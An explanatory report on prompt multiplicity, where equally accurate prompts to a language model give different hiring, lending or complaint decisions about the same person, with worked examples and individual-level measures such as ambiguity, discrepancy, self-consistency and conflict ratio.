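# Prompt multiplicity and arbitrariness in consequential AI-assisted decisions

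## How a prompt can settle an applicant's outcome

Prompt multiplicity occurs when several prompts perform about equally well with the same language model but lead to different decisions about the same people. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a reply. The prompt is what an organisation writes to tell the model what to do. It contains the instructions, the criteria, any worked examples and the form of the answer, but not what the applicant has sent in. Prompt multiplicity matters most for consequential decisions, meaning those that seriously affect a person's access to work, credit, housing, education, benefits or similar goods.

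Suppose someone applies for a job as a backend software engineer, and the employer runs the résumé through a language model. One prompt contains the job description and an instruction to answer "shortlist" or "reject". The model returns "shortlist", so the applicant advances. Another prompt contains the same job description and an instruction to score the applicant's suitability from 0 to 100, and the employer advances everyone who scores at least 60. The model's average score for this résumé is 59.5, so the applicant is rejected.

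The applicant and the cutoff of 60 are invented, but the model's answers are real. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, gave a synthetic résumé for this role to MiniMax-M3, a model whose weights anyone can download. Over 20 runs the score averaged 59.5, just below the cutoff, while every run in the shortlist-or-reject format returned "shortlist". However, the researchers had deleted the evidence for three required qualifications from the résumé, so an employer could fairly say that the shortlisting prompt produced the wrong answer.

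### From the file to an answer

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. Software picks one piece and adds it to the end, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text. The model receives the prompt and the applicant's file together as one passage, and everything in that passage can affect the probabilities. The developer has already fixed the model's internal numbers, and the employer does not normally retrain the model for the vacancy, so the prompt is most of what the employer controls.

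Prompts for this kind of work can be very short. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), Gao, Jiang and Yan told fourteen models to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether a candidate should go on to a phone screen. The loan experiment in *Accept or Deny?* (2025) used three wordings of one task, describing the model as an expert "with extensive knowledge in financial analysis", a financial analysis expert with knowledge of credit assessment, or a financial expert skilled in judging creditworthiness. In all three, the model must answer Y if the person is likely to repay and N if not, and a credit officer would probably have no reason to prefer one wording over another.

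Other differences between prompts look just as harmless but can change how the model reaches its answer. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) includes several versions of a prompt for choosing between two résumés. The original tells the model to justify its choice in a sentence or two before answering, and to abstain if the candidates are equally qualified. A human-written rephrasing keeps the three permitted answers but omits the request for a justification and the rule on when to abstain. When the model writes a justification first, it then generates its answer from text that includes that justification. The two prompts therefore set up somewhat different computations, although a manager skimming them might call them the same instruction.

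A prompt can also include facts about the world. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had language models choose between no action, a non-monetary action and money as the remedy for consumers' complaints about financial firms. The prompt stated how often firms had historically responded in each way, including with money about 3% of the time. Those figures record what firms did, but nobody had established that the firms were right, so Priest treats all the results as conditional on a prompt that contains the figures. Another organisation might reasonably have left them out.

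Then there is the answer format, the form in which the model must reply. Roy and colleagues compared six:

- shortlist or reject;
- a grade from 1 to 5;
- a score from 0 to 100;
- a checklist that marks each qualification as present, absent or unclear;
- a choice of the stronger of two candidates;
- a ranking of four candidates.

With the last two, an applicant's result depends on who else is in the comparison and, in practice, on the order of the résumés.

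Chance can also change the outcome. If the software picks each piece of text at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities, the same prompt and the same file can produce a "yes" on one run and a "no" on the next. A setting called temperature controls the amount of this sampling randomness, and at a temperature of zero the software always takes the most probable piece. Answers can still differ between runs at that setting, which is why Roy and colleagues ran each résumé 20 times at temperature zero. An employer will usually run it once. If an applicant gets different answers under two prompts, the cause may therefore be chance rather than the prompt, and telling the two apart requires repeated runs.

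The applicant's own wording is another source of variation. Most of Priest's experiment tested this by rewriting each complaint in 36 styles, with instructions to preserve the facts, and checking whether the remedy changed. A remedy that changes with the complainant's wording is a problem in its own right, but complainants at least choose their words, while job applicants don't choose the employer's prompt.

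### From an answer to a decision

A score affects an applicant's outcome only through a rule for using it. The most common rule is to advance only applicants who score above a threshold. *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026), from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the usual sequence. After a person applies, the employer's system analyses the application for certain words, skills or qualifications, and may then score, rank or filter it. High scorers may go on to an interview, while an application below the threshold may fail before any recruiter has looked at it.

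The employer sets the threshold, which often reflects capacity more than merit. One company in the ICO's *Key findings* receives around 10,000 applications a year for 100 places, so it must reject almost all of them at some stage. The same score can also mean different things from different models. For each of four models, Roy and colleagues looked for the cutoff that best reproduced that model's own shortlist-or-reject answers, and the cutoffs ranged from 53 for MiniMax-M3 to 73. If the employer in the opening example had used a threshold of 53 instead of 60, the applicant's average score would have cleared it and the two prompts would have agreed.

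A prompt that moves scores by a few points can change the outcome for applicants near the cutoff, but most applicants are unaffected. When the model answers only "yes" or "no", there is still an implicit cutoff, since some résumés only just get a "yes", but the employer cannot see which applicants are close to it.

Some automatic rejections don't depend on how a prompt is worded. The ICO also found employers using what recruiters call "kill questions", such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK. A fixed rule decides the outcome from the applicant's answer.

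### Where organisations use such systems, and where people remain

There is good evidence that AI is used in hiring, but less for its use in other decisions, and surveys seldom separate language models from other automation. *The State of AI in HR 2026*, from SHRM, the American association for human-resources professionals, reports on a December 2025 survey of 1,908 HR professionals. It found that 39% worked in organizations that had adopted AI in HR, while 54% worked in organizations that had not and had no plans to that year. Recruiting was the most common area of use, reported by 27%. SHRM (2026) lists résumé screening and candidate matching among the common uses, along with writing job advertisements, which does not involve screening applicants.

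Evidence on language models in particular comes from descriptions of products. Roy and colleagues describe recruitment tools that use these models to extract skills and job histories for matching, and to assess candidates against recruiter-approved qualifications. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, a large supplier of screening software, must face class-action claims of discrimination. The ruling shows how much can depend on such software, but not what part a language model plays in it. Priest writes that firms increasingly use language models to sort and resolve complaints, but this is a premise of the study, which did not measure it. The loan prompts in *Accept or Deny?* come from an experiment and are not evidence that any lender uses similar ones.

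A decision can count as solely automated even if a person formally makes it, although organisations often cite that person's role in answer to worries about these systems. For *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO took evidence from more than 30 employers who volunteered it between March 2025 and January 2026. It concluded that many of them were probably relying on solely automated decisions for part of the process, though most of them thought they were not. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* explains the gap with the example of a manager who sees each candidate's answers alongside a red, amber or green result. The manager is trained to review every candidate, but in practice reads the greens, looks at some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts those red rejections as automated, even though the manager clicked the button.

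The manager looks least at applicants below the cutoff. This is a problem because they include people who fall just short under one prompt but would have passed under another.

Human reviewers can keep this kind of variation from changing outcomes when they examine applications themselves. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) report an experiment inside the admissions process of a selective American university, with 19,545 applications. Two prediction models of similar accuracy placed more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the scale, and the researchers randomised which model's score admissions officers saw. The more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. These were conventional statistical models without prompts, but the finding plausibly extends to variation caused by prompts if reviewers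 use the output in a similar way. The university never used the score as a threshold, and officers read essays and recommendation letters whatever the score was. Reviewers who rely more heavily on the output can be swayed by it. Roy and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment on résumé screening in which biased recommendations from a language model altered reviewers' decisions.

### From many models to many prompts

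The worry that an outcome might depend on an incidental choice by the system's builder is older than language models. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that several models can often fit the same data about equally well, each implying a different explanation of how the data arose. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting testimony about one event. According to *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020), Breiman was concerned with explanation, because when several models fit, nobody should assume that any one of them shows how the world works.

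Marx and colleagues shifted the focus from how models explain data to what they predict for individuals. Two models can explain the data differently and still give everyone the same prediction, which leaves applicants little to complain about. Predictive multiplicity occurs when models with similar overall performance disagree about individuals. For example, if two models each get 10 out of 100 applicants wrong, with no overlap, they are equally accurate but disagree about 20 people. On a well-known dataset for predicting reoffending, Marx and colleagues found that the choice among models within one percentage point of the best affected the prediction for 44% of individuals.

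Research on prompts began with the discovery that language models are affected by details that should not matter. Work in 2022 showed that reordering the examples in a prompt could change a model's accuracy. In 2023 Melanie Sclar and colleagues showed that a formatting change as small as an added space could also affect a model's results. Prompt sensitivity is the term for any change in a model's output or accuracy when the prompt changes. Researchers mostly treated it as an engineering problem, where the task was to find the prompts that gave better accuracy.

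Ganesh (2025), in *From Model Multiplicity to Prompt Multiplicity*, brought the two lines of work together. Ganesh's starting point is that developers, who used to train a model for each task, now increasingly write a prompt for a finished general model, so the choices that once went into training go into the prompt. Ganesh proposed studying prompts as others had studied models, by holding the model fixed and examining how prompts with similar accuracy differ on individual cases. The paper focuses mainly on users who write their own prompts. A job applicant is in a weaker position than these users, who can at least rephrase the question and try again.

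Prompt multiplicity differs from prompt sensitivity in that the prompts perform about equally well. Suppose that rewording a prompt lowers a model's accuracy from 85% to 70%. This is prompt sensitivity, and the obvious remedy is to use the better prompt. The people whose answers changed can also be told that this happened because the worse prompt made more mistakes. In a case of prompt multiplicity, the rewording might leave accuracy at 85% but change the answer for one applicant in ten. Accuracy then gives no reason to prefer either prompt, and a developer who watches only the overall figure will not notice the change.

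Teams that built tests of factual accuracy for language models made this oversight when they paraphrased their prompts, found that total scores were stable and did not check whether individual answers changed. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, examined the individual questions. On one medical test, changing the prompt changed the answers to more than half of the questions but barely affected accuracy. That test consisted of exam questions, not decisions about people.

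By this standard, the software engineer's case shows prompt sensitivity and perhaps nothing more. Roy and colleagues found that 0-to-100 scores generally reflect a change in qualifications better than shortlist-or-reject answers do. An employer could cite that as a reason to prefer the scoring prompt, and the rejected applicant, who lacks three of the job's requirements, would also have been given a reason for the rejection. But suppose both prompts ask for a score and sort the whole pool of applicants equally well, yet one consistently gives this applicant 58 and the other 62. The applicant can say that nothing in the résumé, the job or either prompt's track record explains the rejection. The employer can say that it had to use some prompt, that any cutoff leaves somebody just below it, and that two recruiters with the same file might also have disagreed. Is the rejection arbitrary in a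 sense that matters?

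## When two prompts are equally defensible

An applicant who scores 58 under one prompt and 62 under another can blame the employer's choice of prompt only if the employer had no good reason for it. Lee and colleagues describe equally accurate models as "equally defensible", but accuracy alone does not make a prompt defensible. A prompt that marks down anyone over 50 might be as accurate as one that ignores age, but the employer could not defend using it.

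The defensible prompt set therefore has three conditions. A prompt belongs to the set if:

- it pursues the purpose that the organisation has stated for the decision, such as finding people who can do a particular job;
- it uses only permissible criteria, which excludes those that the law forbids and those unrelated to the purpose;
- it performs within a stated tolerance of the best prompt that the organisation has tested.

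The performance condition adapts a definition for trained models from Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi's *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025). They set a threshold for each of several performance measures and treat two models as interchangeable if their differences on every measure are within the thresholds. Comparing each prompt with the best one keeps small gaps from adding up. With a tolerance of 2 points, 83.5% accuracy is close enough to 85%, and 82% is close enough to 83.5%, but 82% is 3 points below 85%, which exceeds the tolerance.

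Several measures are necessary because accuracy treats all mistakes alike. Out of 100 applicants, one prompt might reject 15 good ones, while another advances 15 poor ones. Both are 85% accurate, but most employers would prefer one to the other. Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues (2024), in *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals*, also object to using accuracy alone, since organisations check models for other things, such as fairness. Each extra requirement can remove prompts from the set. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) suggests imposing such requirements first and then measuring how much disagreement remains.

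The organisation has to choose the tolerance, and should do so before it sees the results. For an employer with 10,000 applicants, a drop of one percentage point in accuracy means 100 more people are assessed incorrectly.

### Different wording or a different policy

Two prompts differ only in wording if a careful person following either one would have the same reasons for and against every applicant. They express different policies if that person would sometimes have reason to decide differently. The language model's responses alone can't show which is the case, because the model may react to differences that a person would ignore.

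A paraphrase is the easiest case, though it still needs checking. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) count a change as preserving meaning if it keeps the right answer the same and removes no information needed to reach it. This works for exam questions, which have an answer key. Messing's stricter rule, in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), requires interchangeable prompts to share the same task or rubric, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. Replacing "impartial hiring assistant" with "neutral hiring assistant" passes. Replacing "experience with Python" with "expertise in Python" does not, because "expertise" sets a higher requirement.

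Reordering a list of criteria also leaves a prompt's meaning unchanged, unless the prompt presents the list as a ranking. Models still respond to the order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports results for models that scored stories and summaries on several criteria at once. In 58 of 60 combinations of model and criterion, the score depended on the criterion's position in the list.

The instructions "advance strong candidates" and "reject weak candidates" look alike and have the same effect on strong and weak candidates. But most pools also contain people who are neither, and only the second instruction lets them through. Psychologists have found a similar difference in human choices. In the career-decision experiments in *Acceptance and Elimination Procedures in Choice* (2000), people kept more options when they eliminated unsuitable ones than when they picked suitable ones,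 and the difference was largest for middling options. An earlier paper, *Elimination and inclusion procedures in judgment* (1997), explains the difference by supposing that people apply two different cutoffs.

The two instructions therefore express different policies on middling applicants, unless the employer defines the terms so that everyone is either strong or weak. For example, it could define a strong candidate as one who meets all five requirements and a weak one as anyone who does not. Even then, the framing may affect a model's answers. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), 82 models answered two logically equivalent versions of a voting problem, and they chose the same option 4.3% of the time in one version and 68.8% in the other. Negation also affected answers in *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026), where open-source models endorsed actions far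 more often when the question said that someone should *not* do them, even after the researchers had corrected for the reversed meaning.

A pass/fail question and a request for a score can use identical criteria, but only the score lets the employer set the cutoff. *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models gave more negative judgements on a yes/no question than on a continuous scale. The underlying assessment may still be the same. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) traced judgements in five open models to a shared internal signal. It found that separate, more fragile pathways convert this signal into each answer format.

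The formats also differ in how finely they can separate people. In *The Format is the Filter* (2026), two randomly chosen candidate responses tied about half the time under a two-way verdict. On a scale of 0 to 100, models effectively used only about 7 to 10 levels. An employer with more passes than interview slots needs another rule for choosing among them. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) found that changing the scale's numerical range moved up to 24% of one model's scores by more than 10 points. A pass/fail prompt and a scoring prompt should therefore count as different policies on where to set the cutoff, at least until the employer has adjusted the passing score so that both advance about the same share of applicants.

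A prompt that weighs experience more heavily is a different policy. Whether it and its rival are equally defensible depends on the purpose. If the job needs someone who can work alone from the first week, the employer has a reason to prefer the heavier weight, and the other prompt is no longer equally defensible. If the stated purpose is only to find capable engineers, both prompts may be equally defensible. The employer can then at least tell a rejected applicant which policy it chose, but it would have much more trouble explaining the order of a list.

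### Why "equally good" is hard to establish

Suppose an employer tests two prompts on 500 past applications, each with a known right answer, and the prompts give different decisions on 100 of them (20%). If one prompt is right on 55 of those 100 and the other is right on the other 45, their accuracy differs by 10 applications out of 500, or 2 percentage points.

That gap is too small to show which prompt is better. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing results case by case, dividing the variance of the differences by the number of cases, and taking the square root. This gives the standard error, which indicates how much the measured gap would typically vary from one sample of applications to another. Here each difference is 1, 0 or −1, and only a fifth are nonzero, so the variance is about 0.20. The standard error is √(0.20/500) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points,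 and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to +6 points. A fair coin tossed 100 times gives a split at least as uneven as 55 to 45 more than a third of the time.

Failing to find a difference does not show that the prompts are equally good. To show that they are within 2 points of each other, the employer needs the whole confidence interval for the gap to fit between −2 and +2. If the prompts disagree on 20% of applications, this takes about 1,900 applications when the measured gap is exactly zero, and about 7,700 when it is one point. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses equivalence tests of this general kind to check whether a model has changed.

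The standard error also grows with the rate of disagreement. If the two prompts disagreed on only 5% of the 500 applications, the standard error would be 1 point. Pairs of prompts that disagree on the most applications are therefore the hardest to prove equally good, and the choice between them matters most to applicants.

Running each prompt more often helps only in part, because averaging over repeated answers reduces the noise in a model's answers but not the noise from the choice of test cases. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the two. In its example, one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. Even if each model always gives the same answer to the same question, the second is not reliably better, because another 100 questions could easily reverse the order.

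If an employer tries 20 prompts and keeps the one with the highest score, that prompt probably owes part of its lead to luck, and the others look worse by comparison than they are. With 500 cases, then, it will often be impossible for the employer to prove that its prompt was better or for an applicant to prove that another was just as good.

### Testing without outcomes

So far every application has had a known right answer, but lenders and employers seldom have one. A lender learns whether someone repays only after making the loan, and an employer learns how well someone works only after hiring them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. If the employer hired 100 of its 500 applicants, it can score the prompts only on those 100, and at the same rate of disagreement the standard error rises to about 4.5 points. Those 100 people also passed an earlier screening, so a prompt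 that works well for them may work badly for the applicants who were screened out.

Using recruiters' ratings or past hiring decisions in place of outcomes would reward prompts that repeat the recruiters' mistakes. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman and colleagues instead build pairs of résumés whose relative qualifications they know. They take a real job advertisement and have a language model write a résumé that meets exactly the required qualifications. They then remove one to three of these to make a weaker résumé, or add one to three preferred qualifications to make a stronger one. For an equal pair, they reword a résumé without changing its qualifications and add names or awards that suggest a different race or gender. The model being tested can choose either résumé or abstain.

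Criterion validity is the share of unequal résumé pairs in which the model picks the stronger candidate, and discriminant validity is the share of equal pairs in which it abstains. Castleman and colleagues tested nine models, the newest from 2025. When the résumés differed by three qualifications, most models picked the stronger candidate more than 95% of the time. When they differed by only one, even the best model, Claude Sonnet 4, did so 87% to 93% of the time, depending on which model had written the résumés.

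The researchers also tried two rephrasings of their prompt, after checking by hand that the meaning had stayed the same. All three versions ask for a justification and include the rule on when to abstain. The effect was small on average, with the human-written version lowering criterion validity by 0.06, but some models changed a great deal:

| Model | Measure | Original prompt | Rephrased by a model | Rephrased by a person |
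|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Criterion validity | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Discriminant validity | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Criterion validity | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Discriminant validity | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | Criterion validity | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5 | Discriminant validity | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

Gemma abstained far more often with the human-written version. Abstaining was a mistake when one candidate was stronger and correct when the two were equal, so which prompt is better depends on which error is worse. For Claude Sonnet 4, the original and the model-written version tie on criterion validity, but Claude picks a winner between equal candidates in 28% of cases with the model-written version and 5% with the original. An employer that measured only criterion validity would put both prompts in the defensible set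 and miss this difference.

The method cannot show which of two policies is right, such as favouring experience or favouring education. In every unequal pair, the stronger candidate has everything relevant that the weaker one has, and more, so prompts with either preference should both pick the stronger résumé. Real applicants often have different strengths, such as a degree against five more years of work. Castleman and colleagues treat good scores as necessary but not sufficient. When they used real résumés from Reddit, criterion validity fell by 0.09 on average.

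### Other reasons why a decision can change

Chance, a model update and the applicant's own wording can also change a decision. To separate their effects from the prompt's, evaluators have to change one thing at a time.

| Cause | What changes | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The organisation's instructions | Run each prompt repeatedly on the same file and model version |
| Sampling noise | Nothing except the run | Repeat one prompt on one file |
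| Model update | The model behind the prompt | Run the same prompt and files repeatedly on both versions |
| Applicant's wording | The file, with the same facts | Run the same prompt and model repeatedly on rewritten files |

A few runs are not enough to measure sampling noise. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) selected 65 requests that a DeepSeek model had approved in one, two or three of four runs. In 34 further runs, only 24 of these requests had an approval rate between 25% and 75%. Romanou and colleagues ran each version of a question only once, so they treat their estimate of wording's effect as an upper bound because it may include sampling noise.

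Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the sampling noise from a comparison of prompts. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), for instance, measures noise with ten sampled runs of one prompt, and the effect of wording with 30 prompts at temperature zero. But a temperature of zero can also make a tiny effect look large. Suppose the probability that the model answers "yes" for an applicant is 55% under one prompt and 45% under another. With ordinary sampling, one run of each prompt would give conflicting answers 50.5% of the time, and two runs of the 55% prompt would conflict 49.5% of the time, so the choice of prompt hardly matters. At temperature zero, the first prompt would give "yes" and the second "no" nearly every time. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. If the employer screens at temperature zero, however, the choice of prompt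 does determine this applicant's outcome, so the test should use the employer's setting.

A model update can change decisions even when the employer's prompt stays the same. To detect such changes, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* first compares two samples from one model to measure how much they differ when nothing has changed. After an update, the employer must also work out the defensible set again, since a prompt that performed well with the old model may not perform well with the new one.

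Even the order of facts in an applicant's own material can matter. *On Psychology of AI* (2025) described two candidates with the same six adjectives in different orders, and ChatGPT tended to prefer the one whose good qualities came first. Published figures on "prompt sensitivity" often include effects like this, because researchers tend to call the whole input a prompt. For example, some of the changes in *Brittlebench* are typos in the exam questions themselves, which are more like typos in a résumé than a reworded instruction.

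### Intention, convention and arbitrariness

Once an employer knows that its prompt made the difference, it may have to explain why it wrote the prompt that way. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi offer a framework for such explanations, designed for people who train models, that sorts choices into three kinds. An intentional choice is one developers make to get a result they want, understanding its effect. A conventional choice is one they make without knowing its effect, because it is common or convenient or because they have no alternative. An arbitrary choice has no predictable relation to the result, so developers learn what it does only by testing. The framework's standard example of an arbitrary choice is the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices during training.

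Prompt choices fit the framework fairly well. Giving experience more weight is intentional if the employer has a reason and knows how it affects the shortlist. Opening with "You are an expert recruiter" or asking for a score out of 100 is usually conventional, since people copy such phrases from templates and other prompts. The order of unranked criteria and the choice between "impartial" and "neutral" are mostly arbitrary. In this framework, "arbitrary" describes how a choice relates to its effects, not whether it wrongs anyone.

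The categories depend on what the prompt writer knew, so the same sentence can be intentional in one company and conventional in another. Ganesh and colleagues also stress that almost every real choice mixes the categories. An employer might choose pass/fail on purpose because it wants quick decisions, adopt the supplier's standard wording, and never consider whether "pass" or "fail" should come first.

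Policy choices that people make by convention are harder to recognise than arbitrary choices between words. A manager who writes "reject weak candidates" because it sounds natural has also decided what should happen to middling applicants, probably without noticing.

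## Measuring how many people are affected and how badly

An employer with a set of defensible prompts can run them all on the same applicants and count the decisions that change. This count doesn't show how evenly the prompts split on each applicant. It can be high because one unusual prompt gives many applicants a different answer, or low when the prompts split evenly over a few applicants and agree about everyone else. Researchers have built separate measures for these situations, mostly for trained models, and the measures apply to prompts with little change.

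Take ten applicants, of whom 1 to 5 are qualified and 6 to 10 are not, and four prompts that each advance five people:

| Applicant | Qualified? | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C | Prompt D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Yes | Advance | Advance | Advance | Advance |
| 4 | Yes | Advance | Reject | Advance | Reject |
| 5 | Yes | Reject | Advance | Reject | Advance |
| 6 | No | Advance | Advance | Reject | Reject |
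| 7 | No | Reject | Reject | Advance | Advance |
| 8, 9, 10 | No | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |

Every prompt is right about eight of the ten applicants, so each is 80% accurate. Each also rejects one qualified person and advances one unqualified person, so even an employer who minds one kind of mistake more than the other has no reason to prefer any of them. Ten applicants are far too few to prove that prompts are equally good, so each applicant is best thought of as a tenth of a large pool.

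In the formulas below, n is the number of people, K is the number of prompts in the set, and k is the number of those prompts that advance a particular person. For example, applicant 4 has k = 2 and applicant 8 has k = 0.

### Counting the people affected

Ambiguity is the share of people who receive different decisions from at least two prompts in the set:

Ambiguity = (number of people for whom k is neither 0 nor K) / n

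In the example these are applicants 4, 5, 6 and 7, so ambiguity is 40%. Marx and colleagues defined the measure to count a person if any competing model decides differently about them than the model a developer would deploy. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi applied the measure to prompts, and count a person if any two prompts disagree. The two definitions give the same number whenever the prompt in use belongs to the set being compared, because if two prompts disagree about a person, at least one of them must also disagree with the prompt in use.

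Discrepancy is the largest share of decisions that would change if the employer replaced its prompt with another from the set:

Discrepancy from prompt p = the largest value of D(p, q) for any other prompt q in the set

Here D(p, q) is the share of people whose decisions differ between p and q. If the employer uses A, switching to B changes the decisions for applicants 4 and 5, switching to C changes those for 6 and 7, and switching to D changes all four. The discrepancy from A is therefore 40%.

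Ambiguity and discrepancy are equal here only because D reverses A's decision on every ambiguous applicant. Without D, ambiguity would still be 40%, but the discrepancy from A would fall to 20%. Marx and colleagues give an example with a wide gap, in which any two of four equally accurate models disagree on 50 of 100 data points, but all 100 points get conflicting predictions across the four models. An employer deciding whether to change its prompt would look at discrepancy, because it can only switch to one prompt at a time. A rejected applicant would care more about ambiguity, because a different answer from one defensible prompt is enough to give them grounds for complaint.

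### Measuring how evenly the prompts split

Ambiguity counts a person the same way whether one prompt in a hundred gives a different answer or the prompts split evenly. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, introduced a measure that distinguishes these cases. They trained 100 models on different random samples of one dataset about reoffending and compared the predictions for two people. All 100 models made the same prediction for one person, but they split evenly on the other, whose prediction was effectively random.

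Their measure, self-consistency, becomes for prompts the probability that two prompts drawn at random from the set give one person the same decision:

Self-consistency = 1 − 2k(K − k) / (K(K − 1))

The formula is based on the K(K − 1)/2 pairs in a set of K prompts. In k(K − k) of these pairs, one prompt advances the person and the other rejects them. For applicant 4 there are six pairs. A and C agree, B and D agree, and the other four pairs conflict, so self-consistency is 2/6, or 1/3. If the same prompt can be drawn twice, those draws count as agreement, and the probability of agreement rises to 1/2.

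The lowest possible value therefore depends on the number of prompts. It is 0 with two prompts and 1/3 with four, and it approaches 1/2 as the number grows. Applicant 4's score of 1/3 comes from an even split, which would score almost 1/2 with a hundred prompts. Averaged over all ten applicants, self-consistency is 73%, so two randomly chosen prompts produce different decisions for 27% of the applicants on average.

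"Drawn at random" is harder to define for prompts than for trained models. In the experiments of Cooper and colleagues, random sampling of the training data determines how often each kind of model appears. Nothing similar determines how often a hiring manager would write prompt A rather than prompt B, so the formula gives every prompt in the set equal weight. If someone adds prompt E, a rewording of A that produces exactly the same decisions, Applicant 4's self-consistency rises from 1/3 to 2/5, even though the employer faces the same choice.

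Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, propose a simpler measure for individuals, partly as a way for suppliers to meet the European Union's rules on AI. The conflict ratio is the share of prompts in the minority:

Conflict ratio = (the smaller of k and K − k) / K

The conflict ratio runs from 0, when all the prompts agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. Applicant 4 has a conflict ratio of 0.5. For yes/no decisions, the ratio carries the same information as self-consistency once K is known, but it is much easier to explain to an applicant, who can be told that three of the ten prompts would have given the other answer. The employer can also calculate it for a new applicant on the day of the decision, because it does not require knowing the right answer.

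To describe a whole pool, Frohnapfel and colleagues choose a threshold, δ, and count the people whose conflict ratio exceeds it:

δ-ambiguity = (number of people whose conflict ratio is above δ) / n

With δ at 0, this is ordinary ambiguity. With δ at 0.45, it counts only people on whom the prompts split almost evenly, and in the example it is still 40%. Adding prompt E lowers all four conflict ratios to 0.4, so 0.45-ambiguity drops to zero. With so few prompts, it also matters whether a ratio equal to δ counts. The paper's formula counts only ratios above δ, but its plain-language explanation uses "at least" δ. For prompts A to E, 0.4-ambiguity is 0% under the formula and 40% under the explanation.

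Averages of individual scores can make a set of prompts look more uniform than it is. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) gave language models five wordings of a request to judge behaviour described in online posts. The paper reports the share of wordings that produced the majority judgement, which for two possible judgements is 1 minus the conflict ratio. Typically four of the five agreed, and the paper reasonably describes the judgements as relatively stable. But if the judgements are yes/no, an average agreement of 80% over five prompts means that ambiguity is at least 50%. It would be 50% if the prompts split 3–2 on half of the posts and were unanimous on the rest, and 100% if they split 4–1 on every post.

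All of these measures start from final decisions. When a system returns probabilities, a cutoff of 50% can turn a trivial difference into a complete conflict, because one prompt's 49% means rejection and another's 51% means an interview. *Rashomon Capacity* (Hsu and Calmon, 2022) measures the spread of the probabilities themselves. Its method finds a common centre for the models' probabilities and weights the models to make their average distance from that centre as large as possible. Distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much probability distributions differ. If C is that largest average distance in bits, Rashomon capacity is 2^C. It runs from 1, when all the probabilities are identical, to the number of possible decisions, which is 2 for advance or reject. Probabilities of 49% and 51% give a capacity of about 1.0002, but applying the cutoff first gives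 2. Values in between are hard to interpret, since even 85% and 10%, which most people would call a contradiction, give only about 1.37. The decision still matters, because the applicant with 49% loses the interview, and Hsu and Calmon recommend reporting both probabilities and decisions.

### How far accurate prompts can disagree

Accuracy puts a ceiling on disagreement. If a yes/no decision has a right answer and two prompts disagree about it, exactly one of them is wrong. Adding the two prompts' error rates counts everyone whom only one prompt gets wrong once, and everyone whom both get wrong twice. The prompts agree about the people whom both get wrong, so these have to come out again, both times:

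D(p, q) = error rate of p + error rate of q − 2 × share of people whom both get wrong

The amount subtracted in the last term is never negative, so disagreement cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates. A and D share no mistakes, so their disagreement reaches the maximum of 20% + 20% = 40%. A and B both wrongly advance applicant 6, which lowers their disagreement to 20%.

Marx and colleagues derive the matching limit for a whole set of prompts. If no prompt's error rate exceeds that of the prompt in use by more than the tolerance, then discrepancy is at most twice the error rate of the prompt in use, plus the tolerance. With a prompt that is 95% accurate and a tolerance of one percentage point, switching to another prompt in the set can change at most 11% of decisions. At 70% accuracy the limit is 61%, which is a weak guarantee.

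Ambiguity has no comparable limit, because each new prompt can be wrong about different people. The four prompts in the example make eight mistakes, but these affect only four applicants. If the eight mistakes affected eight different applicants, ambiguity would be 80%, and a fifth prompt that was wrong about the remaining two would bring it to 100%. Each of the five prompts would be 80% accurate, and switching from one to another would change no more than 40% of decisions.

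In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Ashwin Singh and Carlos Castillo prove that average self-consistency is lowest when mistakes are spread as evenly as possible across people. For four prompts with 80% accuracy, the minimum is 60%. The average in the example is higher, at 73%, because some of its prompts make mistakes on the same people.

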